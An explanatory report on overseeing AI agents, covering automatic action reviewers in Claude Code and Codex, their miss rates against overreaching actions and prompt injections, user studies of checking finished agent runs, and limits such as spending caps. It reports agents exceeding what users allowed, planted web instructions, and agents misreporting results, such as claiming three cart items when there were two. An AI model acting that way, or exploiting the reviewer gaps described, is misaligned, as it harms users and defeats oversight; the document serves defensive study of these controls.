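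According to Anthropic, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a review, because programmers can inspect the edits later. Other actions go through a fast filter that tends to block, and anything it flags gets a slower review. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. A separate scanner looks for planted instructions in what Claude reads. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude asks the user what to do. If the program is running where nobody can answer, it ends the run.

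Both companies have published how often their reviewers let dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer | Test | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Codex | invented cases of going too far | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
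| Codex | invented prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The first row may be the most realistic, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of these misses, the reviewer recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission. A programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a user who says "sort out my flight" hasn't necessarily agreed to a non-refundable ticket.

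The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that fooled most of the testers. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A tired human adds almost nothing to a good automated reviewer when the danger is obvious. Anthropic doesn't claim that the reviewer is better than a careful person, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The reviewer may also do much worse when the danger is less obvious. Machine Heart's article *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which it missed 81% of risky actions in deliberately ambiguous cases.

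In an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues show the reviewer reducing interruptions to the user by a factor of 240. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

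Much of this depends on the sandbox, and a GUI agent working in the user's accounts has no equivalent. Nearly everything it does on an airline's website happens outside the user's control. Clicks are also harder to review than commands. A written command shows what it will do, but a reviewer can't tell whether a click at a point on the screen means "Pay" or "Go back" without seeing the page. A reviewer that sees the page also sees any text an attacker has planted there, which is one reason Anthropic keeps the contents of files and web pages from its reviewer in Claude Code.

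OpenAI's automatic reviewer can't approve Codex's requests to use a desktop program through the screen. OpenAI says those requests still go to the user. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its personal and team plans, but the error rates it has published are for Claude Code.

One test did include agents that used a browser through screenshots. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Automatic review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published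 these results.

Reviewers of this kind look for danger, but most mistakes in an errand aren't dangerous. Buying a ticket for the wrong Friday, for example, looks much like buying one for the right Friday. A model can also check whether the job is complete. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), a "manager" model turns the task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence that each has been met, and sends the agent back if something is missing. One such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78% on a job that required 15 files. But the score measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

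### Finding errors in a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about reviewing a GUI agent's work. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a browser and records its plan, actions and screenshots.

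In the first study, people ran three errands at the same time and could watch, step in or try again. Adding a pizza to a cart went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts, but listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. The hardest errand was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, where ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three ended up with the right answer.

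Some errors were in the record itself. One person ordered side dishes with the pizza and read that the agent had added three items, but the cart contained two. Other errors were assumptions that the person had never thought about. The agent usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

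The second study tested shorter ways of presenting the record. People had to decide whether an answer the agent had already produced was right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process looked reasonable, an impression that a flowchart gives of almost any process.

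Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new display and tested it on 12 other people. Each person judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

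Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected fewer right answers. Judging by the averages, they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. So people reviewed faster with the new display but caught no more errors, and they were more confident about the errors they missed. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since the display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

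Zhao and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time or which files it had produced. With a better display, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. But they knew what to look for, and the researchers told them where to find it. A user checking a finished errand first has to work out what might be wrong, and wouldn't think to search the record for "Washington resident" without already suspecting a problem.

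### Looks fine to me

Programmers have the same difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code was correct. In another third, it had a visible failure, which an automatic check caught and a comment pointed out. In the rest, it had a silent defect, which the check didn't catch. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

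People readily spotted the visible failures because they couldn't move on until the check passed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

People did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they checked something relevant to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero. Good checking also took time. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

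A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### When programmers watch and when they review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. At most they glanced at its progress, or looked more closely if a run took unusually long. When they found a problem partway through, correcting the agent often failed, and some preferred to stop it and start again.

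They put more effort into the time before and after a run. Beforehand they set rules, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small pieces are a main reason nobody needed to watch, since each run was short and its result easy to check. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that works alone for an hour.

The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards, and how much they reviewed depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. To save time, they treated a good plan as evidence of good work, relied on passing tests, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. The last of these shortcuts is the most worrying, because people then check least where they are least able to notice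 a mistake by chance.

GUI users can copy some of this by settling the details before a run and giving the agent one small errand at a time. But they have no test suite for a holiday booking, and no tool that highlights everything the agent has changed across five websites. The closest substitute for a test is a record from another source, such as the airline's email. A date or price is easier to check than a page of code, so users may catch more silent defects than the programmers did. But the aquarium errand shows that ordinary questions can hide defects too.

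### Limits set in advance

Limiting what an agent can do can prevent harm even when nobody notices its error. The simplest limit is to have the agent prepare something and leave the last step to the user. An agent that saves ten emails as drafts can finish its run while the user is out, whereas one that asks before sending each email stops at the first. The user still has to read the drafts, and may forget to send them. This works better for emails than for flights, because a fare can change before the user books.

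A spending cap lets an agent buy things but limits how much money it can lose. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (June 2026) reports that the two companies planned to let users set caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and decide when it must ask them. Visa would handle refunds and disputed payments. A cap enforced by the payment system holds even when the agent has misunderstood the user or is following an attacker's instructions. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewer models to ever guarantee that. A $20 cap would have stopped Fowler's $31.43 egg order. But a cap checks only the amount, so a $350 cap would still let the agent book the wrong flight if it cost less than that.

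Businesses can set finer limits. For agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, OpenAI requires human approval by default for actions that change something, and the builder can restrict the values an action accepts. A company could presumably use these restrictions to let an agent email only the company's staff. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A traveller could similarly restrict an agent to three airlines, but it would then miss a cheaper flight on a fourth.

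Separate accounts limit what an agent can reach, as with the Gmail accounts Google planned for its work agents. A prepaid card holding only a trip's budget limits what the agent can spend.

Undo can take the place of continuous watching only if someone notices the error in time. Programmers can go back to an earlier version of their files days later. A traveller who has 24 hours to cancel a ticket for free can check it that evening. If the ticket is non-refundable, that check may find a mistake too late to get the money back. Paying slightly more for a refundable fare can therefore be reasonable if it means the traveller doesn't have to watch the agent.

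All of these take some effort to set up, and some people put in more than others. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings. Most users of a shopping agent will probably keep the defaults too, so the choice of defaults matters more than what other settings are available.

### Buying a flight with all four

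Suppose a user in Chicago has to be in Boston for a wedding on Saturday. The user asks the agent to compare flights on three airlines' websites and buy one that costs no more than $350 and arrives before 8 p.m. on Friday.

Before leaving, the user spends three minutes on the instructions, restricts the agent to the three websites, gives it a card with a $350 cap, and tells it to choose a fare with free cancellation for 24 hours. While the agent works, a reviewer model checks its actions against these instructions. When it has found a flight, it sends one request showing the date, times, airports, baggage and total price. That evening, the user compares the airline's email with the wedding invitation, without relying on the agent's summary. If the request and the email take a minute each, the user has spent five minutes on the booking. Here is how the safeguards would handle four possible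 errors:

| Error | Limits | Reviewer model | Confirmation | Review that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text directs the agent to a fake ticket site | block the site | probably stops the purchase | helps if the user reads the seller's name | too late, unless the bank reverses the payment |
| The agent adds a seat upgrade that brings the total to $370 | block the payment | may stop it | helps if the user reads the total | in time if the airline refunds it |
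| The agent picks a flight on Saturday | no help | may notice the wrong day | helps if the user reads the date | in time to cancel |
| The agent overlooks a flight that is $40 cheaper | no help | no help | no help | no help without a new search |

The confirmation is the only one of the four that can delay the purchase while the user is in a meeting. The user could remove it by telling the agent to buy any flight that meets all the conditions. The limits would still protect the user's money, but they might not stop the agent from booking a Saturday flight, and the evening check would then be the user's only chance to catch the mistake. Removing the confirmation is therefore reasonable only if the ticket is refundable.

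These safeguards do little to reveal that the agent missed the cheaper flight. The request, the card statement and the airline's email would all be correct, so the user would have to repeat the search to find out.
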